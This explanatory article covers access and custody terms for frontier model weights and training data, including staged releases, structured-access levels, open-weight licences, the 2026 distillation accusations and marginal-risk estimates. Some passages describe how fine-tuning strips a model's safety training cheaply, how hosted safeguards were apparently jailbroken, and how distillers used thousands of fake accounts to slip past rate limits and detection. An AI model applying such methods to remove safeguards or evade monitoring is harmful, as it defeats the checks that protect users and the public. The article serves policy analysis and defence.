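# Access and Custody Terms for Frontier Model Weights and Training Data

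## What model weights and training data are, and why terms are attached to them

Access and custody terms are the conditions under which the developer of an AI model, or a government with authority over that developer, lets others use the model, inspect it, or hold a copy of it or its training data. These terms can appear in a public licence, a contract between two companies, a vetting scheme for security researchers or an export order. Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

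A frontier model consists of many numbers, called weights, and a much smaller amount of code that sets the order in which a computer multiplies and adds them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, describes weights as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour. Producing the weights takes most of the money and data, so access terms mostly concern them and only secondarily the code.

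### How training turns data into weights

Training starts from weights with random values. A program takes a passage from the dataset, hides the next word, and has the model assign a probability to every word that could come next. If the model gave probability p to the correct word, its error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The program then calculates a small change to each weight that would have lowered the error, makes those changes, and moves on to the next passage. Any knowledge the model has of French or chemistry comes from an enormous number of these small changes, since nobody writes it in by hand. Developers usually then train the model further to answer questions, carry out tasks and refuse some requests.

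GPT-2, a language model that the American company OpenAI announced in February 2019, is a small and well-documented example. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that the model has 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI picked the pages by following links on the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three points from other users. It trained the model only to predict the next word.

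### Running, fine-tuning and hosting

Running a model means loading its weights into the memory of computer chips and computing answers to the inputs, or prompts, that people send. Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, which changes its weights and therefore its behaviour. OpenAI gave the example of a GPT-2 model that, after further training on Amazon reviews, wrote reviews for a requested star rating and product category. Hosting a model means running it on one's own servers and letting others use it over a network, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Users of a hosted model have access to it but do not possess a usable copy. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if the licence restricts how they are used.

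A safeguard is a trained refusal, automatic filter, monitoring system or account rule meant to stop misuse. Jailbreaking is getting around a model's safeguards, often by wording a prompt so that the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse.

Whether a safeguard still applies after a model is downloaded depends on whether it is part of the weights or runs on the developer's servers. Mistral Large 4 has safeguards of both kinds. The French company Mistral opened a hosted preview of the model on 6 October 2026. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported that the company would monitor use of the preview and block malicious requests automatically. On 29 October, Mistral put the weights on Hugging Face, a public repository of models. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the company says that the model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests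 about cyberattacks in the company's own tests. Those refusals are part of the weights, so a downloaded copy includes them, but the monitoring and blocking run on Mistral's servers and don't apply when someone runs the model elsewhere.

### What a trillion weights cost to make, copy and run

Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion weights, according to the technical documentation summarised in menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*. The size of the file is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one occupies, so Large 4 takes up about 1.05 terabytes at one byte per weight and about 2.1 at two. vLLM's guide *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* gives a raw size of about 134 gigabytes for a model with 128 billion weights, which is consistent with about one byte per weight. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists another open-weight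 model with 320 billion weights and one, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 2.8 trillion. At one byte per weight, even Kimi K3 would take up only about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive.

Training a model takes far more time and computing power than copying its weights. *Mistral Large 4*, Lautier's article for the French site Mac4Ever, reports that Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its European data centres, then spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts at a task) between the preview and the release. Spheron, a cloud computing vendor, says the previous model, Mistral Large 3, takes one to two hours to download as a file of about 675 gigabytes. At the same speed, a version of Large 4 that stores each weight in one byte would take roughly an hour and a half to three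 hours, and whoever downloads it does not have to repeat any of the training.

The cost of running a copy lies between the two. Large 4 sends each step of its computation through only four of 128 specialised sub-networks, plus one that is always on, so it uses about 52 billion weights at a time, but all the others must still be held in memory. The examples in Mistral's documentation use eight data-centre chips, and a version that Mistral has compressed to about 610 gigabytes needs four. For now, hardware limits who can use a copy more than the file itself does. It would be unwise to rely on that limit for long, because people without the hardware can rent it, and Lautier mentions more heavily compressed versions from a third party, at 233 to 378 gigabytes, that fit in the memory of a desktop Mac, though nobody has published a measurement of how much quality this compression loses.

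### Why the terms have to come before the copy

A copy of a weights file contains the same numbers as the original and works the same way. Copying leaves the original in place, so an owner can lose exclusive possession of a model without finding anything missing. Physical goods such as jet engines are easier to control, partly because a thief who steals one cannot easily make more, whereas a thief who steals weights can copy them.

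The holder of a copy can also alter it. Fine-tuning changes the same numbers that encode a model's trained refusals, and Özcan and colleagues judge that a holder can alter a model's outputs with minimal cost and effort. They also point to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small changes that standard tests often failed to catch. In an early demonstration of deliberate alteration, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions and showed that the resulting models could write propaganda for them. GPT-2 had no trained refusals to remove, so the experiment shows only how readily a holder can give a model a new purpose. OpenAI reported the result in its November 2019 announcement releasing the full model.

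An owner also cannot recall a copy of the weights. Pierre Stock, an executive at Mistral, told Journal du Net that cutting off access becomes much harder once the weights are on machines all over the internet. He offered this as a guarantee to customers that they need not fear someone switching their model off. Özcan and colleagues describe the same fact as the absence of an undo button. Both descriptions are accurate, and the central dispute over open release is how to weigh them against each other. For example, Mistral (2025) introduced Large 3 as an open-weight model and has set 31 October 2026 as the date for deprecating it in favour of Large 4. Deprecation is ordinarily a first step towards withdrawing a hosted service, but people who downloaded Large 3 can go on running it for as long as they like.

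Licences partly fill the gap, but a file still works when its holder breaches the licence. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that people in China put open-weight models from the American company Meta to military use, which Meta's licence expressly forbade. After the transfer, an owner has at most legal remedies, and only against a holder whom the owner can identify and a court can reach. The owner must therefore put any technical protections in place before the copy leaves.

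### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI acted on this reasoning in 2019, when researchers commonly published their models in full. In February it withheld the full GPT-2 weights, the dataset and the training code because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. It published a version with 124 million weights, which MIT Technology Review put at 8 percent of the full size. Versions with 355 million and 774 million weights followed in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI called this a staged release and said it was meant to "give people time to assess the properties of these models" after each step.

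During the staged public release, OpenAI also gave four research institutions early access to the larger models. It published the non-commercial legal agreement it had developed for such sharing, as it announced in August. One partner, Cornell University, had people rate the credibility of text from each size of model. The average scores out of 10 were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, adds that the company had found minimal evidence of misuse by then.

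It is hard to tell how much the staged release achieved. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own equivalent of GPT-2, and in November it conceded that motivated people can replicate a language model without any release. The delay therefore gave some time for study and discussion but did not confine the capability to OpenAI. The lack of observed misuse is equally consistent with the policy having worked and with the model never having been very dangerous.

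Staged release also fails if the weights leak early. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Developers continued to stage releases. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, treats GPT-2 as the precedent for the phased releases of 2026. Mistral's 23-day gap between hosted preview and download could count as a short example, although Mistral was also still training the model during that time.

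### What is different about training data

Like model weights, a dataset is a file that can be copied exactly, and copies cannot be recalled. Its holder can also alter it by deleting records, relabelling them or adding false ones, but this changes a model's behaviour only if someone trains on the altered version.

When the material is public, withholding a dataset protects less than withholding weights. OpenAI kept back the GPT-2 dataset but described how it had chosen the pages, so a competent group could collect mostly the same ones. To rebuild the weights, the group would also have to pay for training. This reasoning doesn't apply to hospital records or private messages, because outsiders have nowhere to collect them from.

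Third parties also have rights in training data. Other people wrote the 8 million pages used to train GPT-2, and OpenAI did not become the owner of the text by collecting it. Writers may hold copyright in a dataset, the people it describes may have privacy rights, and a company that supplied part of it may have set contractual conditions. A developer may therefore be free to publish its weights but not its training data. Özcan and colleagues list privacy and competitive advantage among the legitimate reasons for withholding data. Many releases that developers advertise as "open" leave out the training data, so Özcan and colleagues prefer "open-weight" to "open-source", which in science and software implies that others can see and rebuild the whole system.

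### Owner, holder, user and regulator

Four parties can have a stake in one model. The owner claims the rights in the weights and sets the terms. The holder has a usable copy of the weights. The user sends prompts and receives answers. The regulator has legal power over one or more of the others. A holder has custody, rather than mere possession, if it owes others duties about security, use, transfer and deletion.

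Large 4's owner, holder, user and regulator are all different parties. Mistral owns the model. According to Lautier, Microsoft was the first cloud company to serve it, on its Foundry platform, which makes Microsoft a holder. A law firm in Lyon that pays Microsoft for access would be a user and would hold no weights. The regulator is the European Union, whose AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. RUSI notes that the EU's AI Office can demand information about such models and evaluate them. Each party can do things that the others cannot. For instance, Microsoft could cut off the law firm's access, but under the licence it needs Mistral's agreement to sell access.

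In other arrangements, one party has two of these roles. On its own API, Mistral is both owner and holder. When an engineering company downloads Large 4 and runs it in its own building, the company is both holder and user, and neither Mistral nor Microsoft sees its prompts.

### The five questions

Any set of terms determines, if only by default, who may have access, to what, where, for which uses, and how the access ends. Access may be to a model's answers, its weights or its training data, and it may be limited to a country, a company's servers or a particular room. Large 4 received two quite different sets of terms within a month, according to Journal du Net and news.at.

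| Question | Hosted preview, from 6 October 2026 | Downloaded weights, from 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | API customers, with a separate private API for selected security firms and state bodies | Anyone |
| To what? | The model's answers | The weights |
| Where? | Mistral's servers | Any hardware the holder chooses |
| For which uses? | Mistral monitors requests and blocks malicious ones | Use, further training and commercial products; offering the model to others as a service requires a separate licence |
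| How does it end? | Mistral closes the account or the service | Mistral has no practical means of ending it |

A government order can also specify who may have access, to what, where and for what use. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary directed Anthropic, an American developer, to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order made no exception for any use. Anthropic then suspended access for all its customers, which RUSI attributes to the difficulty of complying, presumably because the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality. A restriction on who may have access is only as effective as the holder's ability to check who its users are. The order also took effect only because users reached the models through a company that could shut them out.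 If the weights had been available for download, the order would not have stopped existing copies from running.

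## Levels of access, from prompts to a copy of the weights

Several arrangements give users more than a model's answers but less than a copy of the model. Most of the terms for these arrangements come from two papers.

### Structured access and the gradient of release

Shevlane (2022) observes in *Structured Access* that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which can write essays or sort posts into categories. A developer can therefore let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane calls this structured access, and it needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building another like it.

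The older approach was to choose which pieces of information to publish. Shevlane thinks this cannot work for a technology with both good and bad uses, because no amount of information lets people do only the good things. His example is the chatbot DialoGPT. Microsoft published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text, because the chatbot's output was often offensive. Only people who found a substitute for the missing code could use the chatbot, and they could use it without limits. He also says the staged release of GPT-2 was not structured access, since OpenAI had no control over any version once it was out.

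A year later, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face placed the options on a single scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Her six levels are fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. A fully open release includes the training data and everything else needed to rebuild the system. As a developer moves toward fully open, outsiders can study more and the developer can control less. Developers decide separately who gets access, which she calls gating. She warns that gating a download is unreliable because approved researchers can pass the file to colleagues.

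### Seven levels

The distance between an API and a download is larger than Solaiman's scale suggests, and developers can divide it further.

| Level | What the user can do | What the developer still sees | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts through an app | Type requests and read answers | Every prompt and answer, with the account | The account or the whole service |
| API | Send requests in bulk and build products on them | The requests, but often not the person behind a customer's product | The customer's key, or part of its allowance |
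| Output probabilities | See how likely the model rated possible next words | The same requests | The feature, but not the numbers already delivered |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Change the behaviour of a private version | The training examples and later prompts | The altered version |
| Internal activations | Study the numbers the model computes between prompt and answer | Which tests ran, but not what the researcher learned | Further tests |
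| Weights in an enclave | Run programs on the weights in a sealed setting | Whatever the setting logs and whatever leaves it | The session, or the key that decrypts the weights |
| A copy of the weights | Anything the hardware allows | Nothing | Nothing, short of a lawsuit |

At the API level, the developer can see much of what users send to the model. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes requests that the Chinese company Moonshot had relayed to Anthropic's model Claude. In these requests, Anthropic could see an archive of surveillance video from cameras in Chengdu and working passwords belonging to several large Chinese companies. The people who typed the requests believed they were using Moonshot's own model, and Anthropic had to infer who they were.

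A user can learn much more about a model from its output probabilities than from its text alone. If the model rates one word at 60 percent and another at 40, a user who sees the probabilities gets the ratio at once, while one who sees only text must ask many times to estimate it. Even an ordinary API can reveal things that a developer has not published. Solaiman notes that the research group EleutherAI used its testing software to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API.

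Fine-tuning through a developer's service lets a customer change a model without having a copy of it. Shevlane expected developers to vet each proposed change. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers used such a service to remove a closed model's safety training. The provider can detect this and delete the altered model. Toh and Jain also cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's downloadable Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Meta could not delete that altered model because the researchers had their own copy.

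For activations, Shevlane suggests that a researcher could send the developer an analysis program and get back only the results. Alternatively, approved researchers could inspect the model's internals themselves and promise not to share anything that would help someone rebuild it. He leaves open how deeply they could look before they had learned too much. An enclave gives more access, since the visitor's own programs run directly on the weights, and it protects the weights only as well as it is isolated from the outside.

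The order is rough, because a visitor to an enclave may have permission for only one test, and the level an outside evaluator needs depends on the claim they are checking. The last two columns change much less than the second until the final row, so a developer can give a researcher very deep access and still end it the same day.

### How practice has moved

When Shevlane wrote, OpenAI sorted the uses of GPT-3 into safe, forbidden and case-by-case, and it discouraged customers from building open-ended chatbots. Such chatbots have since become the ordinary way to use a model, and developers now restrict who can use the most capable models. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, on 7 April 2026 and gave access to about 50 industry partners. At least one group gained unauthorised access through one of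 Anthropic's vendors. Solaiman's warning about gated downloads therefore applies to gated services too, although a host can cut off unauthorised access once it notices.

Developers have also started to reveal less at the same level of access. Claude now gives users a summary of the reasoning it generates before answering, and Anthropic encrypts the full version.

One objection to structured access is that it lets the developer decide how everyone else may use the model. Shevlane replies that publishing a model gives each person the freedom to use it but no say in how others use it, so it does not distribute power in the sense that matters to a democracy. He wants governments or independent bodies to set the rules of access. His point about publication is fair, but it defends structured access only where such bodies exist. Toh and Jain, writing in September 2026, still describe the transfer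 of these decisions from developers to regulators as a proposal.

### Access, possession and the case between them

Access means being able to use or inspect a model, and possession means holding a usable copy. A user has possession if they could still run the model after the developer cut every connection. They could not do so at the first five levels, but they could at the last. For an enclave, it depends on who has the key, since an encrypted copy is unusable without it. Whether remote use is legally an export is a separate question that each government decides for itself.

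Distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), makes this distinction less clear. The distiller never receives the teacher's weights but ends up with a student model that keeps working even after the teacher's developer closes the distiller's accounts.

The distiller sends the teacher many prompts, records the answers, and trains the student on them as on any other text, with the same error of −log p for each word, where p is the probability the student gives that word. Access to the teacher's output probabilities improves this training because the student can learn about every likely word at once from each prompt. If the teacher gives word i the probability qᵢ and the student gives it pᵢ, the error becomes −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ, which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

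Companies can also use a teacher in other ways. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. Other prompts asked for written-out reasoning, which shows the student how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

Distillation is not improper in itself. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that Google distils its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and that academics commonly distil commercial models in their research. Just Security calls the campaigns disclosed in February 2026 adversarial because they used fake accounts and infrastructure for evading detection, and deliberately circumvented defences.

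### The accusations of 2026

In February, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, CNN). The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June (*Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*, Tom's Hardware). Anthropic's September report extended the accusation to seven companies.

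| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
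| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

All these counts come from Anthropic, which attributes the campaigns using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. The rows cover different periods, so they cannot be used to rank the campaigns by speed. The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap and cannot be added together. The September figure may be higher because the campaign surged in July, when it could have been near its peak of almost 3 million exchanges a day, or because Anthropic identified some accounts only later.

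The US government has sided with the developers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" in an April memo reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory against six companies, which Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) since late 2024 and called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies' agreement with Anthropic adds some weight to the accusations, though the agencies may have relied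 partly on the same company records. Their list also differs from Anthropic's by including StepFun and omitting Xiaomi and SenseTime.

PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander". CNN asked DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot for comment in February and printed no answer from any of them. Liu noted that DeepSeek had not publicly addressed OpenAI's allegations. Such silence is weak evidence of anything, since a company may have legal reasons for it.

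Independent commentators have mostly questioned what the accusations establish, not whether the traffic existed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not measure how much China's AI sector owes to distillation. An analyst quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, observed that such beliefs shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not". Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's complaint with the company's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors over its training data. The comparison bears on Anthropic's standing to complain but does not change the facts. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it cites the campaigns to support the chip export controls it already favoured.

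### How much of a model gets across

The number of exchanges harvested measures effort, but not how much the student model improved. Measuring the improvement would require training one copy of the student on the harvested exchanges and another on an equal amount of ordinary data, then comparing them on tasks that the harvest did not cover. Anthropic says its own distillation research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and software tool use from fewer exchanges than the companies collected. It adds that a student can become more capable in dangerous areas of biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either. These results would be important, but Anthropic's report gives no scores, model sizes or methods for them, so nobody outside the company can judge how large the gains are.

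According to Axios, however, the White House memo said that distilled models seem to match American ones but rest on "fragile foundations". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that distillation copies the whole model, although a government might well prefer to believe that its rivals' products are brittle.

Some of the conduct Anthropic describes also suggests that the transfer of ability is incomplete. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's, and DeepSeek forwarded requests in a similar way. A company whose model had become as good as Claude would have less reason to do this, though Moonshot may have been short of chips, and it saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The totals therefore include exchanges that served customers as well as deliberate extraction, which is another reason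 not to treat them as a measure of transferred ability.

The student models were also already capable. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the transcripts for supervised fine-tuning, which comes after the long initial training on text, and that extraction on this scale requires advanced chips. On that evidence, distillation shortened the last part of the work, but it is not known by how much.

### Does enough access amount to possession?

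It is tempting to conclude from all this that a developer who sells enough access has in effect given the model away. The argument needs four premises:

1. A user can collect enough answers before the developer stops it.
2. Those answers contain what a student needs to match the teacher on every task that matters.
3. The user has a capable student and the chips to train it.
4. Whoever holds a model that matches the teacher possesses the teacher.

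Given the numbers above, Premise 1 sometimes holds, but the developer can affect whether it does. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to extract hacking abilities from Anthropic's Fable model, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to older or rival models that it judged less protected. Premise 3 holds for only a few companies, whereas anyone who can rent the hardware can run a leaked file.

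Premise 4 is false as stated. The distiller gets a student model with different weights and any faults the student's training introduced, and cannot examine the teacher's activations. Someone worried about cyberattacks may reply that only performance matters, and that the student is if anything more dangerous because Anthropic says Claude's safeguards do not transfer. This is a good reply, but it works only if premise 2 is true. Nobody has published evidence for premise 2, and the forwarding of customers' requests is weak evidence against it.

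So the argument fails, mainly at its second premise, but a weaker claim holds. Access can give a well-equipped competitor possession of transcripts and a student model trained on them, and the developer can recall neither. Competitors can also buy transcripts. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought exchanges from data vendors who had logged other people's use of Claude. Shevlane had already listed training a new model on an old one's outputs as something reproduction controls must prevent. Distillation is better understood as a failure of those controls than as proof that access and possession are the same.

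### The terms against distillation and what they cost

Liu reports that most leading developers of closed models forbid customers to distil them. Such a ban gives a developer grounds to close an account, but it does little to stop a company that opened the account under a false name. It restricts customers who obey their contracts more. For example, a university group might train a small model on Claude's answers to study distillation. Toner describes this kind of work as normal research, but under a strict ban the group would need permission.

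Shevlane suggested rate limits, which cap the requests an account may send, as a guard against copying. But distillers can keep each account's requests low by using many accounts. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account for the whole campaign. Even at Alibaba's peak, almost 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts comes to under 860 each. These averages hide differences between accounts, but a programmer whose coding assistant sends a request at every step could plausibly send that many in a working day, so a limit low enough to stop the distillers would also stop the programmer.

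Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as many variations of one prompt aimed at one narrow ability. But a researcher testing a model's reliability may also send thousands of variations of one prompt. Anthropic has described its automatic classifiers for this traffic but has not said how often they block honest customers.

Identity checks make fake accounts harder to obtain. Anthropic can require a suspicious user to prove who they are, and it has tightened verification in programmes for students, start-ups and security researchers because distillers often exploited those programmes. This burdens people who are likely to have little money or paperwork. The checks also don't stop a distiller who uses a stolen API key, since the key belongs to a customer who has already passed them.

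Regional blocks are the least selective of these terms. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, which excludes Chinese hospitals as well as AI laboratories. Many of those excluded turn to proxy services, which resell access through networks of fake accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says proxy operators often save their customers' conversations without consent and sell them to laboratories that want training data. The block makes direct extraction harder, but it also helps create a market in transcripts, including those of people who use Claude for ordinary questions.

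Hiding the model's reasoning may work better than any of these, because it makes each exchange less useful to a distiller, no matter who holds the account. But honest users lose the reasoning too, so a programmer trying to find out why Claude made a mistake now has only a summary to work from.

Governments could impose penalties that a private company cannot. Export controls do not currently cover unauthorised distillation, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. The White House plan that followed the April memo mostly involves sharing information with developers and helping them coordinate, though officials are also exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the plan will frighten the Chinese laboratories.

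## Open weights and the balance between openness and misuse

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the controls it would have if it hosted the model. Whether publishing is wise depends mostly on how much harm the release would enable beyond what people can already do, and on how soon someone else would publish an equally capable model.

### Open weights, open source and open data

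The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must let anyone use, study, change and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the weights, the training code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition does not require the dataset itself, so a system can be open source without open data, which is data that anyone may download. A group can also publish a dataset without training a model on it.

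Most open-weight releases meet neither standard. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese developers who publish weights withhold the training data, the code that prepares it and the training code. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* adds that downloading a model does not necessarily give users unrestricted rights to modify or redistribute it.

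A weights-only release leaves out material that matters more to researchers than to criminals. Misusing a model requires only the weights and the code that runs them, but a researcher needs the training dataset to check whether the model solved a test problem or had already seen it. Such a release therefore carries nearly all the risk of a fully open one but only part of its scientific value.

### What a licence can enforce

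Licences for weights range from a few permissive sentences to long lists of forbidden uses. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence, a short text originally written for software. Meta has used both a gated download and a licence with use limits.

| | MIT licence | Llama-type licence | Gated download |
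|---|---|---|---|
| Example | GLM-5.2 | Llama 2 and later versions | The first LLaMA, 2023 |
| Who may download? | Anyone | Anyone who accepts the terms | Applicants whom Meta approved |
| For which uses? | Any | Most, but not weapons, warfare or other listed uses; companies with over 700 million monthly users need separate permission | Non-commercial research |
| Main duty | Keep the copyright and licence notice | Credit Llama and pass the terms on | Keep the files private |
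| Remedy for a breach | A claim over the missing notice | Ending the licence, then a lawsuit | The same, against a recipient whose name Meta knows |

Z.ai has almost nothing to enforce. A criminal who uses GLM-5.2 to write malware breaks the law but not the licence.

A Llama-type licence gives Meta grounds to sue over a forbidden use. It works best against large companies, which have public products and would rather negotiate than go to court. The 700-million-user clause is therefore probably the easiest part to enforce, but it protects Meta's commercial position more than it protects safety.

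With a gated download, the developer checks applicants before sending them the weights. Meta announced LLaMA, with versions of up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023 and sent the files to researchers who applied and accepted its terms. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. Those who got the files this way had never accepted Meta's terms, so Meta could not sue them for breach of contract. It would have needed a property right such as copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights, because a program produces them rather than a person.

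### The case for withholding weights

The case for keeping a highly capable model's weights private rests on four claims:

- Release is permanent.
- Anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards.
- The model without safeguards would cause harm that would not otherwise happen.
- Other developers would not soon publish something just as capable.

All four have to hold. If the last were false, for example, the developer would give up the benefits of release without preventing the harm.

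Releasing a model's weights is permanent, but it need not do permanent harm. People still have copies of GPT-2, and nobody fears them, because the world has adapted and better models exist. This argument works fairly well for cyberattacks, since an attack on a software flaw stops working on machines whose owners have installed the fix. It works less well for biology, where defences such as vaccines take much longer to reach people. In either case, a developer who waits can still publish later, but a release cannot be undone. That is a good reason to wait whenever the developer expects to learn something useful soon, though not to wait forever.

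Experiments strongly support the claim about safeguards. The Llama 2 experiment showed that further training can cheaply remove a model's refusals. Toh and Jain conclude that a developer's test results do not apply to later versions of the model. The developer tests one particular file before release. Other people then alter it, combine it with other models or connect it to software tools, and upload the results for still others to alter. Nobody has to test these later versions.

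Defenders of open release can respond that people can bypass hosted models' safeguards too. The US government cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 over a possible jailbreak of their cyber safeguards, according to Lawfare. A fair comparison must therefore recognize that hosted models' safeguards can sometimes be bypassed, while users can remove those on open models. The host still has an advantage because it can fix a flaw once it knows about it. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, whereas Z.ai cannot update a copy of GLM-5.2 on someone else's computer.

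A better answer is to publish a model that lacks the dangerous skill, so that removing its refusals enables little harm. Developers can try this by filtering hazardous material out of the training data or by reducing the skill after training. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that the Chinese company Tencent cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Someone with the weights and suitable data could in principle train the missing skill back in, but that takes more expertise than removing a refusal. The approach also makes the model less useful to defenders, since finding a flaw to fix it takes much of the same skill as finding it to attack.

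### Marginal risk

Whether a model would cause harm that would not otherwise happen is a question about marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), define this as the risk that open models add to what people can already do with existing technology, such as closed models or a search engine. An estimate of it has six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
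2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk that remains.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open weights, and that some disagreements arose because studies had covered different steps of the risk assessment.

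If H is the expected harm in a year, the marginal risk of publishing weights is

M = H(publish) − H(do not publish).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals carry out 50 successful attacks on hospitals each year with the tools they have. If a developer offers a new model only as a hosted service, a few criminals get around its safeguards and the total rises to 55. If the developer publishes the weights, the total would rise to 80, but hospitals use the model to find and fix weaknesses, which prevents 10 attacks. The marginal risk of publishing rather than hosting is then (80 − 10) − 55 = 15 attacks a year. If someone else would have published an equally capable model four months later, the release accounts for only a third of that difference, or 5 attacks, which at $2 million each cause $10 million in damage. Blaming the model for all 70 attacks that year would put the damage at $140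 million.

The result is sensitive to the guesses. If hospitals used the model well enough to prevent 30 attacks instead of 10, M would be −5, and publishing would reduce the harm.

Rare disasters are harder to handle this way. Suppose publishing the weights adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic that kills a million people. Over the same four months, the expected number of extra deaths is 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 4/12, or about 33. A government might accept that number for a useful technology, but it has no good way to check the 1 in 10,000 estimate, and an error by a factor of 100 would change the decision.

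Judging each release by its marginal risk can also miss cumulative harm, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten developers each add 15 attacks a year, each can truthfully call its own addition small while the yearly total rises by 150. A regulator therefore needs to track the total increase as well as the risk each release adds.

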